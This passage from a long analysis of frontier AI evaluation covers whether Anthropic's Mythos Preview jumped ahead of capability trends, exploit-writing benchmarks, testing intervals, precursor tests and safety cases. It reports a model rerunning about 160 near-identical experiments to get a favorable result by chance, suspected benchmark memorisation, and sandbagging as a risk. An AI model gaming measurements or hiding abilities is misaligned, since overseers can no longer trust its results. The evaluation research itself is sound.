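| The same, with a better software test and a few additions | 161.5 | 2 (range 0.3 to 4.5) |
| Conversion from Anthropic's index | 161 | 1.6 (range −1 to 4) |

On Anthropic's own chart, the same analysis puts the model five to seven months ahead. Both results can be right, because a model two months ahead of the industry would be six months ahead of Anthropic's own trend line if the company's earlier models trailed the industry's best by about four months. The two indices also use different tests. Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, and acknowledges that another reasonable choice could make Mythos Preview's lead look larger or smaller.

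Individual benchmarks give mixed results. Mythos Preview was about three months ahead of trend on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, and about 1.2 months ahead on Humanity's Last Exam. On a test of finding obscure facts on the web, it scored below a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its largest lead, ten months, was on SWE-bench Verified, the least trustworthy of these tests. OpenAI had found material flaws in at least 16.4% of its problems, many of which reject correct solutions. A model that solved only the sound problems would score at most 83.6%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have passed more than half of the flawed ones, which suggests it had memorized some answers. Anthropic maintains that memorization was not the main reason for its gains on such tests.

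The industry's trend is the right one for judging whether AI progress as a whole has accelerated, and it gives only weak evidence of acceleration. But Anthropic's safety team has to prepare for Anthropic's next model. The company's own trend is more useful for that, because the team cannot infer its next model's capabilities from another developer's progress.

### The leap in exploit writing

General indices average over many skills, and the skill that worried Anthropic rose much faster than the average. In one of its tests, a model receives a set of known crashes in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, with some of the browser's defences removed. The model has to turn a crash into an exploit that reads a secret and copies it elsewhere. In an earlier, less formal version of this task, Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. The table sets later results from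 250 trials per model beside the index values from the reduced set of evaluations:

| Model | AECI | At least partial control | Full exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 154.1 | 35.2% | 1.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | 68.8% | 8.8% |
| Mythos Preview | 158.3 | 86.8% | 70.8% |

The model that almost never succeeds and the one that usually does differ by 4.2 index points. In log-odds, the gain per index point is no larger between the second and third models than between the first and second, so the results are consistent with a smooth but very steep S-curve. Three models are too few to establish such a curve, and the trials were not independent, since almost every successful run by Mythos Preview used the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed those bugs, the model still did better than its predecessors.

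The intermediate models in the table came out after Mythos Preview, so Anthropic did not have them as a warning. The partial scores might have helped, because Sonnet 4.6, an earlier model, gained partial control in 8.8% of trials even though it never produced a full exploit.

The UK's AISI found a similar pattern when it tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. According to *How good is Mythos?*, Opus 4.6 had completed 28 steps in the best of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of ten attempts. The best run improved by only four steps, but the number of complete attacks rose from zero to three. GPT-5.5, which came out soon afterward, completed the attack in two of ten attempts.

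Analysts disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was ahead of trend in hacking. *How good is Mythos?* pools several cyber tests and puts it only 0.75 months ahead, slightly less far ahead than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks into a cyber index. On this index, Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 is about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

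Epoch AI traces much of the disagreement to two causes. First, some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. In early May no model had completed AISI's harder simulated attack, but the April version later succeeded in three of ten attempts. Second, many of the first comparisons relied on tests that both models had nearly mastered. On CyberGym, where models reproduce known flaws in real software, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. *How good is Mythos?* treats this near-tie as the strongest evidence against a large jump, but Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym has almost no room left to tell such models apart. On ExploitBench, a newer test with a maximum of 16 points, Anthropic reports scores of 3.66 for Opus 4.7, 5.45 for Opus 4.8 and 9.90 for Mythos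 Preview.

Epoch AI's explanation is more convincing because it accounts for both sets of results. Time-horizon measurements have a similar ceiling, set by the longest task in the test. Testers who keep using old tests will tend to miss a jump just when models become strong enough to be dangerous.

The case for a jump is weaker for finding flaws than for exploiting them. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded across 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for them, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. In curl, which is heavily audited, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools.

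A seven-month lead in exploit writing would fall far short of AI Impacts' ten-year cutoff for a discontinuity. But it is longer than the six-month limit in Anthropic's 2025 testing rule, so a developer that used the cyber trend to predict its next test results could have been a full testing interval behind.

Anthropic noticed early in training that Claude Mythos Preview was likely to be very capable. Before giving an early version to most of its staff, it held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour, which it had never done before. It later chose to restrict the release, although its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to.

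### The threshold of doubled progress

Anthropic is interested in the slope of its capability trend because it is concerned that AI could speed up AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold for automated research that its models can cross in two ways. The first is being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is a doubling in the rate of progress in general capability, with automation plausibly a substantial cause. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI.

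Doubled progress means two ordinary years' worth of progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. In a year of doubled progress, it would grow 81-fold. A developer that tested at every fourfold increase in effective compute would then have to test about every four months instead of every seven or eight.

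The slope ratios for Mythos Preview, 1.86 and 4.3, are on either side of 2. Anthropic did not have to decide which was right, because it concluded that AI had not caused the bend. It gave four reasons:

- It could trace the gains it had identified to human research. The people involved told Anthropic that the AI models of the time had not helped them much.
- The slope measures progress up to Mythos Preview, so any help from AI would have come from earlier models. Mythos Preview's own effect on research will show up only in its successors.
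- The fourfold gain in productivity that staff reported speeds up overall progress by much less, because research also needs compute to test ideas.
- Staff had made early claims that the model had independently produced major research results, and these shrank when the company looked into them.

The first reason would be enough if outsiders could check it. Anthropic calls it the most direct evidence but the hardest to support in public, because the details are commercially sensitive research. The company did give external reviewers more information. The second reason is sound, but it provides little reassurance about the next model.

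The third reason depends on an uncertain conversion from productivity to progress. Anthropic estimates that progress would double only if productivity rose about 40-fold, roughly ten times the observed gain. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, that power is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain in productivity speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.3. But if the power were 0.4, the same gain would speed up progress 1.7-fold, and a gain of less than sixfold would double it. The fourth reason is weaker than it looks, as Anthropic acknowledges, because the company followed up only the claims of success.

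Anthropic could no longer use its automated research tasks to determine whether Mythos Preview had crossed the capability threshold, because the model beat the top human thresholds on all of them. On one task, it made a program run 399 times faster, and Anthropic equates a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of expert work. The company therefore relied mainly on its experience of using the model, which did not seem close to replacing its researchers. In one case, the model ran about 160 further experiments, most of them on identical code, to try to get a favorable measurement by chance. Of 18 staff surveyed, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the capability threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier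 model.

The company has reached the same conclusion about later models. It reasoned that Opus 4.8, being weaker than Mythos Preview, could not have crossed a threshold that Mythos Preview had not. It judged Mythos 5 well below its human engineers, and external testing by METR was consistent with this. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 rates that model's research abilities as comparable to those of Mythos 5 and again finds no dramatic acceleration caused by AI.

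The threshold makes sense for detecting the feedback loop between AI and AI research, but it is poorly suited to detecting jumps in general, because a breakthrough by human researchers never triggers it, however large. If Anthropic's account is right, Mythos Preview was such a case. For a safety team facing a suddenly dangerous model, it makes little difference at first whether people or AI made the breakthrough.

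### Whether the gain was large for its compute

All of these comparisons measure progress over calendar time. Approximate continuity concerns progress relative to inputs, and Anthropic has not disclosed how much compute it used to train Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 has a public ECI value of 155.2, and estimates for Mythos Preview range from 160.35 to 161.5. At the rate Cunningham and colleagues used, 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute, roughly 2.2 to 2.6 times as much effective compute would account for the gain of five or six points.

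The published scores fit three possible cases. In the first, Anthropic used the same methods as for Opus 4.6 and about 2.4 times as much training compute. Mythos Preview would then be as capable as the trend implies, and it seemed early only because the larger training run came early. In the second, Anthropic used the same amount of compute, and the whole gain came from better methods. In the third, it used ten times as much compute, and the model fell well short of the expected gain of about 15 points. Anthropic's account of human research advances counts against the first case but leaves the other two open, since Anthropic could have combined better methods with a larger training run.

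By this calculation, the step to Mythos Preview was smaller than the fourfold increase in effective compute that used to trigger Anthropic's tests. The conversion from the index is rough, and under the 2025 rule the company would have judged effective compute by tasks in risk-relevant fields, where the gain was probably larger. The rule also had a six-month trigger, and Anthropic tested the model extensively. But a developer that used only general capability to decide when to test could have gone from Opus 4.6, which almost never wrote a working Firefox exploit, to a model that did so in most trials, without triggering a new test.

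Outsiders could largely settle whether this was a jump relative to compute if Anthropic published the training compute of both models and small-scale measurements of how much its new methods help. Research effort would remain harder to measure. A company worried about helping its competitors could show the figures to an independent reviewer, who would publish only the conclusion.

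## How often to test and how wide a margin to keep

A safety team that cannot tell whether its next model will follow the trend still has to decide when to test it and which results should make the company act. Early company policies called for testing each time effective compute grew by a set factor, between two and six depending on the policy. The EU's Code of Practice requires a safety margin but does not specify its size. Whether a testing interval is cautious enough depends mostly on how steeply the success rate on the dangerous task rises with compute.

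### One task, three curves

As an illustration, take an invented task, breaking into a company's network, on which success follows an S-curve in the logarithm of effective compute. Success climbs from 5% to 95% as compute grows tenfold. If the current model succeeds 5% of the time, a model with twice the compute will succeed about 24% of the time, one with four times the compute 65%, and one with six times 84%. The table adds a steeper and a gentler curve, again starting from 5%:

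| Compute growth needed to climb from 5% to 95% | Success after 2 times | After 4 times | After 6 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 50% | 95% | 99% |
| 10 times | 24% | 65% | 84% |
| 100 times | 11% | 24% | 34% |

On the steepest curve, models go from nearly always failing at one test to nearly always succeeding at the next, a single fourfold interval later.

The Firefox results for Anthropic's recent models give a rough estimate of how steep a real curve is. Full exploits rose from 1.2% to 70.8% of trials over 4.2 points on the company's capability index. If those points correspond to as much compute as points on Epoch AI's index, the rise took a 1.9-fold increase in compute, and going from 5% to 95% would take only about twice the compute. This estimate is weak because the two indices have different scales and the trials were not independent, but it is a good reason not to treat the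 tenfold curve as pessimistic.

### What a run of failures proves

Testers have to estimate a model's true success rate from a limited number of trials. A model with a true rate of 5.8% has a 5% chance of failing 50 independent trials in a row, so 50 straight failures are consistent with a true rate of up to about 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. On the tenfold curve, a fourfold step raises a 6% rate to about 68%, so a developer could see no successes in one round of tests and then train a model that succeeds in most trials.

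The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the 50 trials were five attempts at each of ten tasks, and the model either always or never solves a given task. The tester then has only ten independent results, which are consistent with a true rate of 26%. A fourfold step from there would raise the rate to 92%.

### A rule for the interval

These quantities fit into one formula. Let W be the growth in compute over which success climbs from 5% to 95%. Over that range the odds of success, p / (1 − p), rise from 1/19 to 19, a factor of 361. The growth in compute that a developer can afford after its last test is then

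R = W^(ln(d/u) / ln 361)

where u is the highest odds of success that the last test allows and d is the odds at which the model becomes dangerous. If a 50% success rate is dangerous, d is 1, and R takes these values:

| Trials without a success | Highest plausible success rate | R if W is 4 | R if W is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 6% | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 2.7 | 5.2 |
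| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.9 | 9.7 |

The choice of danger level matters as much as the number of trials. A 10% success rate may be dangerous enough if an attacker can keep trying. On the tenfold curve, 50 failures would then allow only a 1.3-fold increase in compute, and 1,000 failures would allow a fourfold increase.

Safeguards also take time to build, and the developer may go on training in the meantime. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each month, and testing and building safeguards together take t months, the testing interval m has to satisfy

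m × gᵗ ≤ R

In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, or 1.7-fold in three months and threefold in six. On the tenfold curve, a developer that runs 50 trials and needs three months to respond should test at every 1.7-fold increase. If it needs six months, no interval is short enough. With 1,000 trials, it could take six months to respond and test only at every 3.2-fold increase. Reliably stopping training at the first success helps as much as a wider margin, because the developer can then leave out gᵗ, the growth in compute while it responds.

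Nobody knows W until models are well into the climb, so the formula is more useful in reverse, to find the value of W that a schedule assumes. A fourfold interval with 50 trials and no delay is safe only if the climb takes at least a 19-fold increase in compute. If the developer also needs three months to respond, the minimum rises to about 60-fold. A company could publish this number for its own schedule, and outsiders could then debate whether it is plausible.

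Even so, the formula assumes that the curve keeps its shape at very low success rates. Hu and colleagues found that performance on some tasks accelerates, so this assumption may be too optimistic. The bottom row of the table depends on it most.

### More attempts at each task

Shah and colleagues suggest larger test sets and many more attempts per task, because today's models often solve a hard problem at least once in many tries. They also mention forecasting only on problems that every model in the series has solved at least once, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. Such forecasts are easier to make, but they exclude every task on which the success rate is still zero.

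Extra attempts are cheap only for short tasks. A thousand attempts would cost about $10,000 on one of AISI's hacking exercises, but at least $3 million on one of its simulated networks. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) tries to reduce this expense by estimating pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, for values of k too large to measure directly. The forecasts use 10,000 attempts in total, and the researchers check them against 10,000 attempts per problem. This method helps estimate how much an attacker would gain by persisting with an existing model, but not how well a larger model would do.

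### Tests during training

Developers can also shorten the interval by testing *checkpoints*, the copies of a model that they save during training. If a training run uses four times as much compute as the previous model's, it has used twice as much by the halfway point. On the tenfold curve, a checkpoint tested then might have a 24% success rate, compared with 65% for the finished model.

However, the halfway model may look weaker than this because it has not yet been fine-tuned. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on practices at the large AI companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests tracking how well the model predicts scientific or technical text, which testers can measure throughout training. Some developers have begun to build dashboards that show such indicators in real time. If an indicator departs sharply from the pattern of earlier models, the developer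 can investigate at once, and can tighten security for the rest of training if further tests confirm the concern. But the Forum says that nobody can yet reliably predict what a given benchmark gain means for real-world ability.

A developer cannot rely only on when the last model acquired a skill to decide when to test the next one. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares ten training runs at each of several sizes of the public Pythia models, with only the random seed differing between runs of the same size. The models learned a simple task, continuing a repeated sequence, at different points in different runs, and some runs at the smaller sizes never learned it. All ten runs learned it at 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models learned it earlier on average. A test halfway through training might therefore find the skill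 in one run and miss it in another with the same recipe. These results come from tests on single examples, so the timing of a broad ability such as hacking may vary less.

### Alert levels

An alert level expresses a margin in compute as a test score. If a score of 50% is dangerous and the alert level is 5%, the developer on the tenfold curve can increase compute 3.2-fold between the alert and the dangerous score. If the alert level is 1%, it can increase compute sixfold, the margin Anthropic first chose. However, a low alert level is of little use unless the test is large, because testers need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success from a model with a 1% success rate, compared with 59 attempts at 5%.

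Google's alert thresholds are one version of this. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* also covers any model that might show an exceptional increase in capability, a trigger that does not depend on a fixed interval. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below the critical ones. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the change, explains that they cover significant but not severe harm and call for a proportionate response. One concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another a model's ability to act stealthily and understand its own situation.

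Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows how such levels work in practice. In a passage quoted in *Gemini 4 Argon*, by the AI commentator Zvi, Google describes a significant step up in capability from earlier Gemini models. The company could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching the first critical level for cyberattacks, the first for help with biological weapons, and the tracked level for stealth. Acting on an alert let Google add new safeguards without first proving that the model had reached a critical level, which is the main benefit of this approach.

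But outsiders can't learn from "cannot rule out approaching" how much of the margin remains. Zvi adds that relying on overall judgment can work in a company with a strong safety culture, but it gives little protection if the managers only want to appear safe.

### Precursor capabilities

Evaluators can also get a warning by testing for easier abilities that a model would need before it could do the dangerous task. For the network attack, these might include finding a known flaw, writing a simple exploit and moving between two machines. Pistillo (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, proposes breaking each dangerous capability into a series of such precursors, which developers would report to government AI safety institutes as soon as internal tests revealed them. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) recommends that standards bodies agree on a shared list of precursors,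 so that companies no longer each choose their own.

The proposal works only if the model needs the precursor ability to develop the dangerous one, and if the precursor appears long enough beforehand. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that developers cannot currently justify either condition. It accepts that some abilities appear in a predictable order. For example, a model will probably learn basic programming before it can hide a complicated back door in a program. But an AI system might succeed in a way its testers had not considered, without the skill they were watching for. The precursor and the dangerous ability might also arise together if both depend on a third development inside the model.

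The warning a precursor task gives depends heavily on how much more compute the full attack needs. Suppose the precursor follows the same tenfold curve as the network attack but reaches every success rate with less compute. If the attack needs three times as much compute to reach the same rate, it succeeds only 6% of the time when the precursor reaches 50%. If it needs 1.2 times as much, it already succeeds 39% of the time. An evaluator who tests only the precursor can't tell these two cases apart. Barnett and Thiergart found no method that could predict the size of such a gap, or even whether there would be one.

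In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) has since measured the gap between a warning sign and the capability it predicts, though only for one simple skill in very small models. Howe trained 30 two-layer networks with identical settings and different random seeds. Each acquired an induction head after between 5,650 and 7,400 training steps. The induction head depends on another head that tracks the previous token, and this earlier head gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of training. An alarm based on the loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, so it mostly detected the change as it happened. Without changing the forecasting rule, Howe then tested it on two new configurations, and the ability appeared within the predicted range in 19 of 20 runs.

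The precursor could still cause false alarms. Howe built an artificial language in which tracking the previous token was useful for reasons other than induction, and altered the training so that the networks could not learn induction. The alarm went off in all ten of these runs. A stricter alarm, which also required an early improvement in behaviour, did not go off in any of them. Designing the stricter alarm relied on knowing how the skill works, and Howe acknowledges that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor of this kind.

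The gap was also small. Across 80 runs, the precursor appeared about 84% of the way to the ability, so the ability took only about 1.19 times as much training as the precursor. A tester who checked at every doubling of compute would see the precursor without the ability only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise, both would first show up in the same check. There is no evidence that dangerous skills have gaps this small, but precursor tests need to be spaced no further apart than the gap, and nobody knows how long it is for dangerous skills.

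### Fine-tuning small models to predict the next one

If models too weak for a task improve at it after some extra training, the amount of training they need may indicate how far they are from managing without it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, turned this into a forecasting method. They describe the score on a task as

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

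where L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing and A sets how fast the score rises. E is the loss at which the score starts to rise. Fine-tuning on examples of the task lets weaker models, with higher losses, get past this point. With D examples, the starting point follows

E = k × (log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants. The researchers fit the formulas to small models fine-tuned on different numbers of examples. They then set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives the loss at which a model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

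They used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a public series of models. They made the forecasts from the 3-billion-parameter version and checked them against versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They then left out the later checkpoints of the small model to see how far ahead the method worked:

| Test | Growth in compute over which the forecast worked |
|---|---|
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 4.3 times |
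| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

The forecasts by Snell and colleagues reach, at best, a little further than one fourfold interval, and on CommonsenseQA they reach less than a doubling. On mathematics, one forecast failed between two that succeeded, so the result is less consistent than the figure suggests. Snell and colleagues contrast the reach of their forecasts with the thousandfold extrapolation OpenAI reported for GPT-4, which covered tasks that small models could already sometimes do.

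The researchers counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss, though many were much closer. Their trial on APPS, hard programming problems that all three sizes of LLaMA 2 almost always failed, shows how generous this margin is. They predicted that the ability would start to appear at a loss 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter version, and estimated that reaching this loss would take a model with about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). At that rate, an error of 0.1 in loss corresponds to nearly a threefold error in model size. Nobody could check the forecast, because Meta had not trained such a model on the same data.

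The method predicts when a score will start to rise, but is not designed to predict how steeply. On the illustrative curves, a developer could use it to decide when to begin frequent testing, but W would remain unknown. The method also needs training examples, often a few hundred. These exist for school mathematics, but a developer would have to produce them for a new kind of attack, and training on them would create a more dangerous model. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

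Later work has predicted performance further ahead on some tasks. In 2026, van Adrichem and colleagues used hints to predict a mathematics score across a thousandfold increase in compute, within one carefully built series of models. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes forecasts based on small models' performance on related tasks, and reports that emergent abilities are harder to predict than others but not entirely unpredictable. These forecasts, too, are for ordinary benchmarks.

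### Spending a limited testing budget

A company also has to decide how difficult its tests should be. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this choice. They place danger on a single scale from 0 to 10 and give each level a sensitivity r, the rate at which tests detect that a model has reached it. A model always fails tests above its true level. If its true level is y and the danger threshold is y*, the chance that the tests have missed the crossing is

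exp(−∫ r(v) dv), with the integral running from y* to y

In their example, the threshold is 5 and danger rises by one level per period. They compare strong tests with weak ones that have a quarter of the sensitivity. Their results match sensitivities of 2 and 0.5. They then suppose that evaluators run out of resources for harder tests, so that sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6:

| Tests | Average delay, if detected | Chance of missing the crossing |
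|---|---|---|
| Strong at every level | 0.5 periods | Almost none |
| Weak at every level | 1.5 periods | 8% |
| Strong up to level 6 | Just under 0.5 periods | About 10% |
| Weak up to level 6 | 1.27 periods | About 40% |

The average delay for weak tests falls in the last row only because it leaves out the crossings that nobody detects. Hard tests matter because a developer that misses the crossing at level 5 can still detect it at levels 6, 7 and 8 if it has tests for those levels. If the threshold lies above the level where tests become sparse, the chance of missing it exceeds 80%.

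A developer that concentrates on hard tests sees little of the trend before the threshold and may conclude that danger is far away. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current level and harder ones. They also warn against starting late, because the developer then has to build more tests in less time with less knowledge of the trend. In one simulation, competition reduces investment in new tests. Estimates of danger stay accurate while the early tests remain useful, then fall far below the true level just after models cross the threshold.

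The numbers are illustrative, and the model leaves out false alarms. Bova and colleagues examined real evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, and concluded that their sensitivities would be hard to infer. The model also separates detection from advance warning. If danger jumps from level 4 to level 8, all the tests in between apply at once, so the developer may well detect the crossing, but only when the AI model is already at level 8.

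Staff and time limit how often a developer can test. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a developer that tests at every 1.7-fold increase must test about every three months, and one that tests at every 1.2-fold increase must test every month. According to the Frontier Model Forum, mostly automated comparisons with earlier models take days. Tests of whether a model near a threshold of concern can overcome a particular obstacle to causing harm take from a few days to a couple of weeks. At the monthly pace, a two-week test would occupy specialists half the time, or all the time if the pace of progress doubled.

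Developers can reduce the work of testing by using quick tests to decide when to run slow ones, as Anthropic did under its 2025 policy. Full simulations of a threat, such as a trial in which novices attempt laboratory work with a model's help, are too expensive to repeat for every model, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests running them periodically to assess risk in general. Some developers install safeguards strong enough for any plausible result and finish their assessments during a limited release. They rely less on the timing of the tests and more on the safeguards.

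## Safety cases that allow for a failed forecast

A company that has chosen its tests and margin still has to explain why the results justify training or releasing a model, and what will protect people if its forecast is wrong. Engineers in other dangerous industries write this explanation as a *safety case*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The developer writes the case before a major decision, an independent reviewer checks it, and a board or regulator decides. The board or regulator assumes the system is unsafe unless the developer convinces them otherwise.

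Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers who follow the method keep a case up to date from the start of development until they decommission the system. An AI developer that did the same would need a case before training began, when it had no model to test.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That claim is too broad to test directly, so the paper breaks it into narrower ones. One is that the model cannot help a technical person without security expertise to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as an apprentice in cybersecurity could. The developer tests this with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find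 a string of characters hidden in a target system. The evidence is the model's scores and the scores of non-experts and apprentices who have only internet search to help them.

These scores support the claim only if a model that fails the exercises would also fail at a real attack. Goemans and colleagues therefore state this as a separate claim, which needs its own support from experts or experiments. They also list *defeaters*, reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. For example, testers under commercial pressure might choose exercises that the model does badly on, and a government's hackers might fine-tune the model on better data than the testers had.

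A safety case also states the conditions under which it holds. In a sample case by Buhl and colleagues, the developer includes a margin for a year of expected gains from scaffolding and prompting, and for additional training that uses over 10% of the pretraining compute. Once the model has used up this margin, the developer must write a new case.

The same sample defines unacceptable risk as at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand or more people. Goemans and colleagues prefer a threshold stated in words, because nobody can yet reliably connect test results to such a number. They seem to be right about current tests, since a few hundred simulated attacks cannot distinguish a risk of one in ten million from one in ten thousand.

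### The inability argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) compares four kinds of argument that an AI system is safe to reasons for believing that a robber will not steal a diamond. An *inability* argument is like saying that the robber is an infant, a *control* argument is like saying that the robber is in jail, and a *trustworthiness* argument is like saying that the robber is honest. A *deference* argument is like relying on the head of a trusted security service, who says that the diamond is safe.

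Developers have mostly relied on inability, arguing that a model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. A *red team*, a group that plays the attacker, lists ways to cause the harm and designs safe tasks that stand in for them. The developer then shows that the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning on human demonstrations. The developer must also argue that the fine-tuning would have brought out any hidden ability, that the red team was about as inventive as real attackers, and that the model will remain unable to cause the harm while people use and modify it.

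Clymer and colleagues consider this argument practical and potentially very strong, but weak for advanced systems. An AI system that could automate half of all cognitive work, measured by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. The argument was easy to make for GPT-2, a model from 2019 that was far from being able to cause a catastrophe. It gets harder to make with each generation of models, and a developer that relies on it needs another argument ready before this one fails.

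### Tested models and planned models

A developer can test a model that exists, but it has to infer the abilities of a model it has yet to train. A case for releasing a tested model depends mainly on whether the tests were realistic and drew out the model's full ability. A case for starting a training run relies on tests of earlier models, so it depends on the same things, but it also needs an extrapolation from those models to the next.

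Smooth scaling can still play a small part in a safety case about a tested model. The developer has to allow for better scaffolding after release, which it can try to forecast. In discussing sandbagging, Goemans and colleagues also argue that a model could not hide an ability from testers who fine-tune it unless its capabilities had suddenly jumped, and that a steady trend in the model family is some evidence against such a jump. But the developer has the model and can test it again if doubts arise.

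Forecasts about planned models are hard to check in advance. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators could earn trust through a record of accurate forecasts, but had no such record in 2024. Developers may train only a few more generations before models become dangerous, which would leave little time to build that record.

### A sample case for a training run

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with four times the effective compute of its current one. It claims that its present security will be adequate, because the new model will fail more than half of its attempts to break into a company's network. A short version of the case might read as follows:

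1. The current model failed all 200 independent attempts at a simulated attack, with the best available tools and fine-tuning.
2. The new model will have four times the current model's effective compute. **Assumes smooth scaling.**
3. With four times the effective compute, a model will still fail more than half of its attempts. **Assumes smooth scaling.**
4. If this is wrong, a test halfway through training will show it. **Assumes smooth scaling.**
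5. The company will then stop training until it has stronger safeguards.

The claim about effective compute depends on the developer's estimate of how much its new methods will help, which it extrapolates from small experiments. The claim about the failure rate depends on how steeply success rises. On the S-curves used earlier for the interval between tests, this claim holds if effective compute must grow at least sevenfold for success to climb from 5% to 95%. The halfway test works only if the skill has begun to show by then.

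The developer can rewrite these three steps so that a reviewer can see what each one assumes. The probabilities here are invented:

| Assumption | Probability | Observation that would withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| The new methods help the full-size model no more than they helped small ones, so its effective compute is at most four times the current model's | 90% | A quarter of the way through training, the new model clearly beats the current one on quick automated tests |
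| Success takes at least a sevenfold increase in effective compute to climb from 5% to 95% | 80% | More than 10 successes in 200 attempts halfway through training, or a faster climb in a similar skill elsewhere |
| If the finished model is going to be dangerous, the halfway test will raise an alarm | 60% | Evidence that a similar skill appeared only in the second half of an earlier run |

A quarter of the way through training, the new model should have had about as much effective compute as the current one, so a clear lead would mean that the new methods work better than expected. The halfway test triggers the alarm at a 5% success rate, which leaves room for chance. On a sevenfold climb, a model that succeeded 11% of the time at halfway would reach 50% by the end.

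If the assumptions about effective compute and steepness are independent, there is a 28% chance that at least one fails. The halfway test would miss 40% of dangerous models. The developer therefore has up to an 11% chance of finishing a dangerous model without warning. The true chance may be lower, because the model could be harmless even if an assumption fails.

A reviewer could challenge the 80%, because the Firefox results for Anthropic's models suggested a climb over only about a doubling of effective compute. If the reviewer lowers the figure to 50%, the chance of getting a dangerous model without warning rises to as much as 22%. The original version of the case contained no figure to challenge.

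Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe during a deployment. To stay within that limit with an 11% chance of a surprise, the developer would need other protections that prevent a catastrophe in about 99 of every 100 surprises. The original case includes no such protections for a model that passes the halfway test and then turns out to be dangerous, so it needs another step. Until the finished model has completed a full set of tests, the developer will store it under the security it would use for a dangerous model, keep it off the internet, and let only testers use it.

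Goemans and colleagues suggest assigning probabilities to the claims in a safety case, although their own template treats each claim as true or false. The probabilities would be judgments, and a company eager to train a model could easily set them too high. But reviewers could compare them with results over time. If a company assigned a 90% probability to each of ten assumptions and four failed, reviewers would have good reason to discount its later estimates.

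Reviewers can also fail to notice what a case leaves out. Clymer and colleagues recommend that independent experts write a *risk case*, which argues that the system is dangerous, for decision-makers to read alongside the developer's case. They cite a similar proposal from an inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics think safety cases can give false assurance. They also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

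### Wider margins and dynamic cases

The simplest way to allow for a jump is to plan a smaller step. If the developer in the example only doubled effective compute, its forecast would hold unless success climbed from 5% to 95% within a 2.6-fold increase in compute. The developer would have to run more rounds of testing or accept a model that might be weaker than its competitors'. Even the smaller step would be too large if success climbed as steeply as the Firefox results suggest, and it would not help if a new training method worked far better than expected.

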